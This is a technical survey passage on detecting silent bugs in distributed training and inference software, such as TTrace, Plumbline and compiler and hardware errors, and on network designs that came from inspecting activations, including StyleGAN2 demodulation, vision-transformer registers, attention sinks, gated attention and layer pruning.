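Hashes can check copies that should be identical, but they can't check a distributed run against a single-GPU run, because the two differ by small rounding errors even when the program is correct. Tensor parallelism changes the order of additions throughout the network, and the order affects how results are rounded. For example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 after each addition, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

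Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, measure the difference between two versions of a tensor as

relative error = size of (A − B) / size of A

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. TTrace uses this measure as follows:

1. It runs the trusted single-GPU program twice. The second time, it randomly changes the input by about the rounding error of the number format, which is up to 0.4% in bfloat16. The relative error between the runs shows how much rounding alone could change each tensor.
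2. The user describes how the distributed program splits each tensor. TTrace uses this description to match the pieces to the tensors of the single-GPU run. It also renumbers layers where necessary, since each stage of a pipeline starts counting from zero.
3. It runs both programs for one iteration with the same weights and data. Hooks record what enters and leaves each module in the forward and backward passes.
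4. It reassembles the pieces, checks for gaps and overlaps, and flags tensors whose relative error is larger than rounding would explain.
5. It runs the programs again, but overwrites the input of every module with the same values in both. An error in one module can then no longer spread to the next.

The last step is an intervention, and it does what simple observation can't. In the following invented example, the bug is in the attention block of layer 2:

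| Module | Expected from rounding | Ordinary run | Inputs overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Layer 2 attention | 0.6% | 38% | 38% |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.7% | 31% | 0.4% |
| Layer 3 attention | 0.8% | 27% | 0.3% |

In the ordinary run, everything from layer 2 onwards looks wrong. After TTrace overwrites the inputs, only the faulty module still does.

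The method works only if rounding errors stay small as they pass through the network. If every layer made them 10% larger, 100 layers would multiply them by almost 14,000, enough to hide any bug. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that the expected error in a newly initialised transformer's activations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The proof assumes that the layers don't amplify small changes much, so the team also measured rounding errors in models with up to 128 layers. These errors stayed within a small multiple of the number format's rounding error, while the errors from two real bugs were about 100 times that size.

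TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs collected from Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, the NVIDIA library that Megatron-LM uses. It also found three new bugs in tests of different combinations of parallelism. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper. One of the known bugs made the embedding layer look up the wrong entries under tensor parallelism. With this bug, the loss took more than 4,000 iterations to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. The correct run took 6 hours and 40 minutes to get that far, whereas TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

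The team shows a correct tensor-parallel run whose errors match the estimate, but doesn't report how often TTrace flags correct programs. That rate matters as much as the 14 detections to an engineer deciding whether to delay a large run.

### What can serve as a reference

TrainCheck and TTrace both need a trustworthy reference. If TrainCheck's example programs all share a mistake, it may learn the mistake as a rule. TTrace needs a version of the model that runs correctly on one GPU, but the largest models don't fit on one. Engineers can test a smaller version, as Jiang, Fu and colleagues did, but some faults depend on scale. Hugging Face reports that several of BLOOM's problems appeared only once training used all 48 machines.

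Neither tool detects a poor design that has been implemented correctly. A deep sigmoid network with vanishing gradients would pass TTrace's comparison, because the gradients vanish on one GPU just as they do on eight. TrainCheck by design doesn't check for poor choices of settings, and a hash couldn't reveal a slowly growing activation anyway. Engineers still need the plots and monitors described earlier to find those faults.

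Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) raise a further objection in *Plumbline*, which describes a system the company uses in production to check training software. When a framework first supports a new model, all its settings share the same new code, so comparing one setting with another can miss a fault in that code. Plumbline takes its references from elsewhere, such as the files of the model's official release. To check a training step, it runs the release's own implementation on an ordinary processor with 4-byte numbers and compares the gradients.

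Plumbline measures noise differently from TTrace. It compares two identical runs of the framework, and it compares the reference in bfloat16 with the reference in 32-bit numbers. A group of layers fails if its relative error is more than four times the larger of these two differences. The error reached 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known defect, and was at least 4.35 times the noise in runs that failed because of a known defect. This gap is much narrower than TTrace's examples suggest, and the second figure excludes any defect too small to fail the check.

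In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five new models and three frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed Plumbline's checks for stable training. Three examples show how different the causes can be:

- When a framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so their shapes still looked right. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training.
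- For GLM-5.3-Flash, the training code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model never learned to stop.
- One setup stored its weights in bfloat16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so an update that small rounds away to nothing. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92% stayed the same.

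Another of these problems resembles BLOOM's. With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, some normalization weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their correct gradient because the code added up the GPUs' contributions twice. Two of TTrace's three new bugs also affected normalization weights. These weights seem prone to silent errors because they need different treatment from the split layers around them, and the loss hardly changes when they are wrong.

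Amazon counted the 61 problems itself, and a human reviewer confirmed each one. Developers had fixed or publicly reported 42 of them, and Amazon was the first to raise only eight of those. Finding the other 34 was still useful, because a team training on an affected version would still have had the bug. Wen and colleagues didn't run TrainCheck or TTrace on the same problems, so nobody knows how many those tools would have caught.

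The same approach works after training, when an inference engine runs the finished model. *Ekka* (2026) describes a tool that finds the causes of silent errors in the engines vLLM and SGLang by matching their activations to those of a reference implementation. The tool diagnosed 17 known issues at an average cost of about $30 each. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the engines' developers confirmed.

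### Errors in compilers and chips

Some silent errors arise in software beneath the code that an engineer writes. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, rewrites a model to make it faster, and sometimes the rewritten model gives different answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* that such errors accounted for 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports over one year. One of them kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training.

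Of the 116 confirmed cases in the study, the most common kind, at 21.6%, involved operations that change a tensor in place. In PyTorch, two variables can refer to the same memory, so adding 1 to `x` may also have to change `y`. If the compiler loses track of that connection, later calculations use the old `y`. Five existing tools for testing compilers together found only 33.8% of the bugs in the study's benchmark. AlignGuard, the tool introduced in the study, uses a language model to rewrite existing tests so that they contain the patterns behind past bugs. It found 23 new bugs, and PyTorch's developers marked 14 of them as high priority. TrainCheck can't examine compiled code because its recording interferes with the compiler.

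Faulty hardware is even harder to anticipate. A GPU can occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected such faults into matrix-multiplication instructions while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults looked like harmless rounding noise, while others corrupted the gradients and led to loss spikes, stalled progress or divergence. A one-step comparison before training can't catch a fault that first occurs weeks later, so engineers also have to monitor the run. In these experiments, recomputing the latest training step was an effective remedy once corruption was detected.

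## Which network designs came from looking at activations?

Looking at activations can sometimes reveal a poor design, something that a comparison with a reference implementation can't do. This section covers designs that change the network itself. It leaves out Glorot and Bengio's initialisation rule and the Kimi team's QK-Clip, which also came from looking inside networks but change how a network trains.

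### AlexNet's first two layers

AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right class was missing from its five best guesses, was 16.4%. The best entry that wasn't a convolutional network had a top-5 error of 26.2%. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody clearly understood why such networks worked so well, and that this left trial and error as the only way to improve them.

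A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each stop, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The results for all the stops form a feature map, and the distance between stops is the stride. AlexNet's first layer had filters of 11 × 11 pixels and a stride of 4.

First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can display them as small pictures. For later layers, Zeiler and Fergus used a "deconvnet", which traces an activation back to the image:

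1. Run an image through the network. Some layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so record where each of those values was.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Work backwards through the layers. In each one, put the values back in their recorded places, replace negative numbers with zero and apply the flipped filters.
4. Display the result, which shows the pattern in the image that produced the activation.

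The pictures showed two problems. Many first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, but few to anything in between. The second layer showed aliasing, a false pattern that appears when samples are too far apart. For example, with a stride of 4, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels appear to repeat every 20. A stride of 2 is short enough to capture their true spacing.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. They had also noticed that a few of these filters dominated the rest during training, so they limited the size of every filter's weights. In the new network, the aliasing was gone and fewer first-layer features were dead. The table gives the percentage errors on 50,000 validation images. Top-1 error counts only the network's best guess.

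| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, published result | 40.7 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| New first layers | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| New first layers and wider layers 3–5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |

Zeiler and Fergus retrained AlexNet as a fair baseline, and their own network's top-5 error was 1.6 percentage points lower, a difference of about 800 images. But they changed the filter size and the stride together, so these figures don't show which change helped. They also list a stride of 2 in the second layer as part of the new design, and they added the connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet's designers had left out to split the network between two GPUs. Separating the effects of filter size and stride would have required training two more networks, each with only one of the changes, for about 12 days each.

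The extra computation may also have helped. Halving the stride applies each filter at four times as many positions, so the first layer does about 1.6 times as many multiplications even with smaller filters. Simply widening layers 3 to 5, one of several size changes that Zeiler and Fergus tried, cut the error by another 0.5 percentage points.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, argues that interpreting visualisations of this kind is subjective and usually done by the method's own developer. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the deconvnet gave no sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of an all-convolutional network. Neither weakness matters much here, because the problems were in the two lowest layers and the error rates don't depend on how anyone interprets the pictures.

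### StyleGAN's droplets

StyleGAN generates realistic images, such as portraits of people who don't exist. One network, the generator, produces images, while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Training also adjusts the generator so that its images are harder to distinguish.

Most of StyleGAN's images contained a blob that looked like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) examined the generator's activations and found the blob in every feature map from a resolution of 64 × 64 upwards, even when it was hard to see in the finished image. It grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling, because the discriminator should have learned to detect such a consistent flaw.

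Karras and colleagues suspected that the droplet came from a normalization step, which rescales each feature map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This step erases any information in the strength of one map relative to another. Suppose a map has 10,000 entries, half of them 1 and half −1. Its standard deviation is 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged. A map of 3s and −3s is three times as strong, but normalization turns it into the same map. If a single entry of the original map becomes 173, however, the standard deviation rises to 2, and normalization shrinks all the other entries to about 0.5 or −0.5. A generator can therefore set the strength of the rest of the map by producing a spike of the right size. Karras and colleagues proposed that the droplet was this spike.

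Two findings support the explanation. Removing the normalization step from the generator made the droplets disappear completely. In roughly one in a thousand images from the original StyleGAN, the droplet did not form and the image was badly corrupted, which suggests that the generator had come to depend on the droplet.

Simply leaving out normalization would have spoiled one of StyleGAN's main attractions. A user can combine the "styles" of two images, which are sets of factors that multiply the feature maps. A style may amplify a map tenfold or more, and later layers can't work properly unless something reverses the amplification. Karras and colleagues therefore replaced normalization with a step called demodulation, which rescales the weights instead of the activations. For each output map, it computes

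modulated weight = style factor × weight

σ = √(sum of the squared modulated weights)

final weight = modulated weight / σ

with a tiny constant under the root to prevent division by zero. Suppose an output map has two incoming weights, 1.5 and 4, with style factors of 2 and 1. The modulated weights are 3 and 4, σ is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If both style factors were ten times as large, the modulated weights would be 30 and 40, σ would be 50, and the final weights would still be 0.6 and 0.8.

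If the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the output's standard deviation is σ before the division and 1 after it. Glorot and Bengio used similar reasoning for initial weights. Since σ depends only on weights and styles, a spike in the activations can't change it, so producing one no longer has any benefit. The guarantee is weaker, though, because real activations don't meet the assumptions exactly.

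The droplets disappeared from both the images and the feature maps. The table compares the generators before and after the redesign. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the statistics of an image classifier's internal features differ between generated and real images. Path length measures how abruptly the image changes when the input changes slightly. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training data, and recall is the share of the training data that the generator can produce.

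| Measure | Faces, before | Faces, after | Cars, before | Cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 4.40 | 4.39 | 3.27 | 3.04 |
| Path length (lower is better) | 212.1 | 175.4 | 1,484.5 | 862.4 |
| Precision | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.685 |
| Recall | 0.399 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.488 |

FID hardly changed on faces, even though the redesign removed a flaw that had appeared in most of the images. A team choosing designs by FID alone would have had almost no reason to adopt this one. The improvement in path length is harder to attribute to demodulation, because the redesign also moved the generator's noise and bias terms and simplified its first layers. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also traces the blobs to activations that grow selectively in this architecture, but removes them with a simpler change, so demodulation was not the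 only fix.

Most of StyleGAN2's improvement in FID on faces came from later changes, one of which also began with a measurement inside the network. The new generator adds up images produced at several resolutions, so Karras and colleagues could measure how much each contributed. The highest, 1,024 × 1,024, contributed less than they had expected, and the results looked like sharpened images of half that resolution. They concluded that the high-resolution layers were too small and doubled the number of feature maps in them. The highest resolution then contributed much more, and FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84, the finished model's score.

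Enlarging StyleGAN2 lowered its FID by 0.47, but enlarging the original StyleGAN also lowered its FID by 0.42, from 4.40 to 3.98. Most of the 0.47 improvement might therefore have come from having a larger network, regardless of what the measurement had shown.

### Extra tokens for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. It adds a class token, whose final value summarizes the whole image. DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, did well on many tasks but badly with LOST, an algorithm that uses a model's internal features to find objects without labelled examples. Its predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST.

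In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in DINOv2's attention maps and found bright spots in plain background areas. They measured each output token's norm, the same measure of size that TTrace uses. Most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens first stood out around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after a third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually belonged to patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours.

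To find out what the tokens contained, the team trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Prediction | From an ordinary token | From a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

High-norm tokens held less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. They didn't consider this harmful in itself, but it replaces information about those patches, which matters for tasks such as outlining objects.

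To provide storage that belongs to no patch, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, with learned starting values, and discarded them at the output. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation. The team trained models with and without registers by three different methods, and in all three the high-norm patches disappeared when registers were present. In a further test on aircraft, a classifier that read a register reached 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from a high-norm patch in a model without registers. This suggests that the registers had taken over the patches' role.

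The benefits were less uniform. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for labelling every pixel of a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9. The share of images in which the LOST algorithm correctly located an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images. It fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned images. OpenCLIP also had high-norm tokens, but they barely showed in the activations that LOST used. An unusual activation can therefore be real and removable even if it wasn't harming the task at hand.

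Retraining a large model to add four tokens takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, obtained a similar effect by editing activations in models that were already trained. They tracked the largest norm through the layers of OpenCLIP and found that it jumped after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches. They then averaged each early-layer neuron's activation over high-norm patches in many images and selected the neurons with the highest averages, which they called register neurons.

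Next, for each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. The same edit to random neurons had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation alone. They also used the edit as a repair, by adding one blank token to the input and moving the high activations there.

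The edit raised LOST's score with the published DINOv2 from 32.2% to 53.8% on the same photographs. The published version with trained registers scored 56.2%. Because the edit leaves all the weights unchanged, comparing the model with and without it is cleaner than comparing two separately trained models. OpenCLIP again gained almost nothing, going from 30.8% to 30.9%.

When Jiang, Dravid and colleagues deleted the high activations instead of moving them, by setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%. As with StyleGAN's droplets, the trained network relied on the high-norm tokens even though they looked like a defect.

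These results come mainly from a few well-known models, and the definition of a high norm varies. Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150 by hand for DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead uses the top 2% of tokens by norm in each model, which allows comparison between models whose norms differ in scale. But this rule selects 2% of the tokens even in a model with no abnormal ones, so it can't show by itself that a model needs registers.

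### Why language models have attention sinks

Many attention heads in language models direct most of their attention to the first token, even though it is often just a marker for the start of the text. One cause is the softmax function, which computes the attention weight of each token as

weight = e^(token's attention logit) / sum of e^(attention logit) over all tokens.

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, and it is processing four tokens that don't include one. If all four logits are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.25, and the head adds an average of irrelevant information to the residual stream. If the first token's logit is 5 and the others are 0, the first token gets 98% of the attention. The head then adds almost nothing if the vector it copies from the first token is small. When an apostrophe appears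 with a logit of 10, it gets more than 99% of the attention.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Of the vectors plotted in the paper, the one the head copies from the start marker has the smallest norm and the one from the apostrophe has the largest.

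Unlike this small vector, the first token's residual stream usually contains massive activations, a few entries far larger than the rest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are nevertheless unusually small, where values are the vectors that a head mixes to form its output. Its keys attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries from other tokens.

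Massive activations make it harder to store activations accurately as 8-bit integers, which engineers often do to save memory. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If the range has to stretch from −1,000 to 1,000, neighbouring values are about 8 apart, so an entry of 1 or 2 becomes 0.

One remedy changes the softmax so that a head can leave some of its attention unused. It adds a learned number b for each head, called a sink term:

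weight = e^(token's attention logit) / (e^b + sum of e^(attention logit) over all tokens)

If three tokens each have a logit of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a third of the attention. With b = 0, the three together get only 2%, and the rest goes to the sink term, which adds nothing to the output.

### Gated attention

Another remedy leaves the softmax alone and reduces the head's output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, define the gate as

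gated output = head output × sigmoid(X × W)

where X is the current token's normalised residual stream and W is a matrix of learned weights. The gate has a separate value for each entry of the head's output. If the gate's input is −4, the sigmoid is 0.018, and an output of 2 shrinks to 0.036. If it is 4, the sigmoid is 0.982, and the output stays at 1.96. A head with a gate can therefore contribute nothing without first finding a harmless token to attend to.

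The team tested gates in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, training each version on 400 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The baseline scored 6.026. The gate lowered this to 5.761 but added 201 million parameters, which might have improved the score by themselves. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowered it only to 5.964. A smaller gate, with one number for each head instead of one for each entry, reached 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters.

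The full gate raised accuracy on MMLU from 58.8% to 60.8% and on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 52.9% to 55.3%. The gates slowed the model by less than 2%.

The team then tested several variants of the gate to see what mattered. The table shows the share of attention on the first token, the largest activation in each layer's output (averaged over layers) and the perplexity.

| Version | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
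|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Gate for each entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Gate for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values, before attention | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Sinks almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the current token, and it could close nearly completely. When the gate acted on the values instead, the largest activation fell by 88%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that massive activations are not necessary for sinks. They also write that gating the values doesn't reduce attention to the first token, although that attention fell by more than a third in their figures.

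The table also suggests that removing sinks was not the main reason for the better perplexity. The gate that can't go below 0.5 left the sinks almost untouched and still achieved nearly half of the full gate's gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to non-linearity. In an ordinary head, one matrix computes the values and another processes the head's output. With nothing non-linear between them, the two are equivalent to a single, rather restricted matrix. A gate adds a non-linear step, which lets the head compute more. Normalising each head's output, which is also non-linear and adds almost no parameters, reduced perplexity to 5.847.

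Gates also made training more stable. In a model with 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, training without a gate failed at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078. At a lower rate, both versions trained, reaching 7.363 without the gate and 7.101 with it. The team had narrowed the gated model's MLPs to keep the parameter counts equal. They suggest that smaller activations lead to smaller rounding errors in bfloat16, but they did not test this explanation separately.

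Unlike in the other cases, the inspection came after the design. Qiu and colleagues first compared about 30 variants of attention, then examined the sinks to explain why the best one worked. They acknowledge that *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) had already used gates to remove outliers from smaller models, and inspection contributed more directly to that design.

Both remedies are now used in released models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned sink term in every head, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. The developers evidently considered the changes worthwhile, but each model also differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of these changes.

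### Do attention sinks do useful work?

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are common because they keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Repeated mixing can make the tokens' representations more and more alike.

As a simplified example of how quickly this can happen, suppose two tokens have the values 2 and 0, and each layer moves both halfway towards their average. The difference between them halves with each layer, so after ten layers it is 0.002. If a sink takes 98% of the attention, each layer moves them only 1% of the way, and the difference after ten layers is still 1.8.

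For real transformers, Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a small change in one token's input can affect another token's final representation:

effect ≤ constant × sum over all paths of the attention weights multiplied along each path

A path is a route that information can take from one token to another through successive layers. A path with two steps, each with a weight of 0.25, contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If a sink reduces both weights to 0.01, the path contributes 0.0001. Larger models and longer texts have more paths, so the team predicted that both would lead to stronger sinks. Measurements on the Llama 3.1 models and on models the team trained agreed with this. In Llama 3.1 405B, 80% of the heads had a strong sink, meaning that on average at least 30% of their attention went to the first token.

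They also ran a direct test on Gemma 7B, changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how the representations of the other tokens changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker, and the attention patterns became smoother. This shows that Gemma relies on its sink to limit mixing. But Gemma had learned to use that sink during training, so the test can't show what a model trained without one would do.

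Qiu and colleagues' gated models do well with few attention sinks, which is evidence against Barbero and colleagues' strongest claim, that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. On RULER, a long-text test, models with and without gates scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). After the team extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens with a method that needs no further training, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the extension, though they have no rigorous explanation.

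Both sets of results fit the weaker claim that a model needs some way to limit mixing. The average gate value in the best version was 0.116, so the gates suppress most of what the heads would otherwise add to the residual stream. They may limit mixing in place of the sinks. Repeating the one-word test on a gated model would be a good way to check.

The question was still open in 2026. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites a paper titled *Attention sinks are provably necessary in softmax transformers*. Gated models still use softmax and have almost no sinks, so such a proof presumably applies only to heads without a gate. As with registers and droplets, the practical lesson is that a network needs another way to do what the anomaly does before a designer removes it.

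### Failed designs that nobody published

AlexNet's revision, StyleGAN2 and registers all began with something odd that researchers saw inside a network. Their explanation of it suggested a change, but they had to train the new design to find out whether the change helped. The results sometimes differed from what the activations suggested. For example, registers removed OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens, but LOST then worked slightly worse.

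These successes can't show how often the approach works, because researchers have little reason to write a paper about an aliasing pattern whose removal made no difference, or about extra tokens that a network ignored. If a laboratory tries 20 changes suggested by odd-looking activations and publishes only the four that improve the network, readers see only successes, even though the true success rate is 20%.

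Some successful studies also report failures. Qiu and colleagues found that gates on the queries, on the keys or after the attention layer's final matrix lowered perplexity only slightly, from the baseline's 6.026 to between 5.981 and 6.017. But those variants came from a systematic search, so they don't show how often inspection leads researchers to a bad idea. To measure that, a laboratory would have to record every change its researchers propose after inspecting a network, before training the new one, and then publish all the results.

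## Can activations show that a layer is unnecessary?

Removing a layer saves memory and computation every time a network runs, so engineers want to know which layers are unnecessary. They can identify candidates with three measurements: the accuracy of linear probes, the similarity between layers, and the size of each layer's contribution to the residual stream. These measurements describe how a layer changes the activations, but researchers have to remove the layer or train a network without it to find out whether the network needs that change.

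### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the class of an image, from one layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as

prediction = softmax(W × activations + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and biases. Training the probe adjusts only these and leaves the network unchanged.

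Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks. The probes' error on ImageNet fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 76% after the seventh block and 31% after the last, and almost every block lowered it. No layer can add information about the image that its input lacked, so the falling error means that the blocks gradually put the information already there into a form that a linear classifier can use.

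Probes can also reveal unused layers. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned to classify handwritten digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half.

A probe can make a necessary layer look unnecessary. Suppose a network must detect whether two inputs, a and b, have the same sign, and each input is either 1 or −1. The first layer computes a + b, and the second takes the absolute value, which is 2 if the signs match and 0 if they differ. The best linear probe is 75% accurate on a and b, 75% accurate on a + b, and 100% accurate on the absolute value. The first layer doesn't improve the probe's accuracy, but without it the second layer would output 1 for every input.

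### Similarity between layers

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares two layers' activations for the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the formula

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each column has an average of zero, and ‖ ‖ is the norm, taken over all the entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It is high when inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other.

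Here are two layers with two neurons each:

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The first neurons are identical and the second neurons are uncorrelated. Multiplying the columns together gives three two-by-two matrices:

XᵀX = YᵀY = [4, 0; 0, 4]

YᵀX = [4, 0; 0, 0]

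CKA is therefore 16 / (√32 × √32) = 0.5.

If we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10 in both layers and adjust the surrounding weights to cancel the change, the network still computes the same function, but CKA rises to 160,000 / 160,016, or 0.9999. The shared neuron's activations are now so large that the difference between the second neurons barely affects the score. Language models can have the same problem, because the massive activations that accompany attention sinks may dominate any comparison between layers.

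Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to the relative scale of different directions in a layer's activations, though it ignores rotations and uniform rescaling of the whole layer. A measure that ignores every reversible linear change can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are input examples. They also found that the directions in which activations vary most are similar across networks with different random starts, which suggests that scale carries information.

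### The size of a layer's contribution

In a network with a residual stream, researchers can divide the size of what a layer adds by the size of the stream it adds to:

relative contribution = ‖layer's output‖ / ‖stream before the layer‖

If the stream has a size of 100 and the layer adds a vector of size 5, the relative contribution is only 5%, but that may still be enough to change the answer. If the top two tokens have logits of 10.0 and 9.9, the layer only has to shift the difference between them by slightly more than 0.1 to reverse their order.

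### Near-identical layers in oversized image networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within image classifiers of different sizes. The deeper or wider networks contained long runs of layers with nearly the same representation, which they called "block structure". Block structure also appeared in smaller networks when they reduced the training data, so it depends on the network's size relative to its dataset.

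Most of the similarity came from the first principal component, the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. This direction dominated the activations of the layers in the block structure and passed through them almost unchanged, like the enlarged neuron in the example above. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the activations, the block structure nearly disappeared. So high CKA alone didn't prove that the layers were doing nothing.

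Two further tests supported the idea that many of the layers were redundant. The accuracy of linear probes improved little from layer to layer within the block structure. The team then deleted residual blocks one at a time, leaving the residual connections in place. Deleting blocks from the middle of the network, where the block structure lay, had little effect on accuracy. Deletions reduced accuracy more in networks without block structure.

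Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks of different depths from scratch, with these accuracies:

| Depth | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 93.5% | 71.2% |
| 56 | 94.2% | 73.3% |
| 110 | 94.3% | 74.0% |
| 164 | 94.4% | 73.9% |

Increasing the depth from 56 to 164 raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. A network of depth 14 with twice as many channels (feature maps) per layer reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10. For a designer, these results are better evidence against the extra layers than the similarity plots are, because they show what a shallower network can learn.

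### Removing layers from language models

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of layers, they compared the directions of the residual stream before and after it:

distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

The distance is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if it turns 90 degrees. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance, then usually "healed" the model with a little further training.

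Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The fall came after about 45–55% of the layers were removed from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models. After healing, removing the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as using activations to choose which layers to remove.

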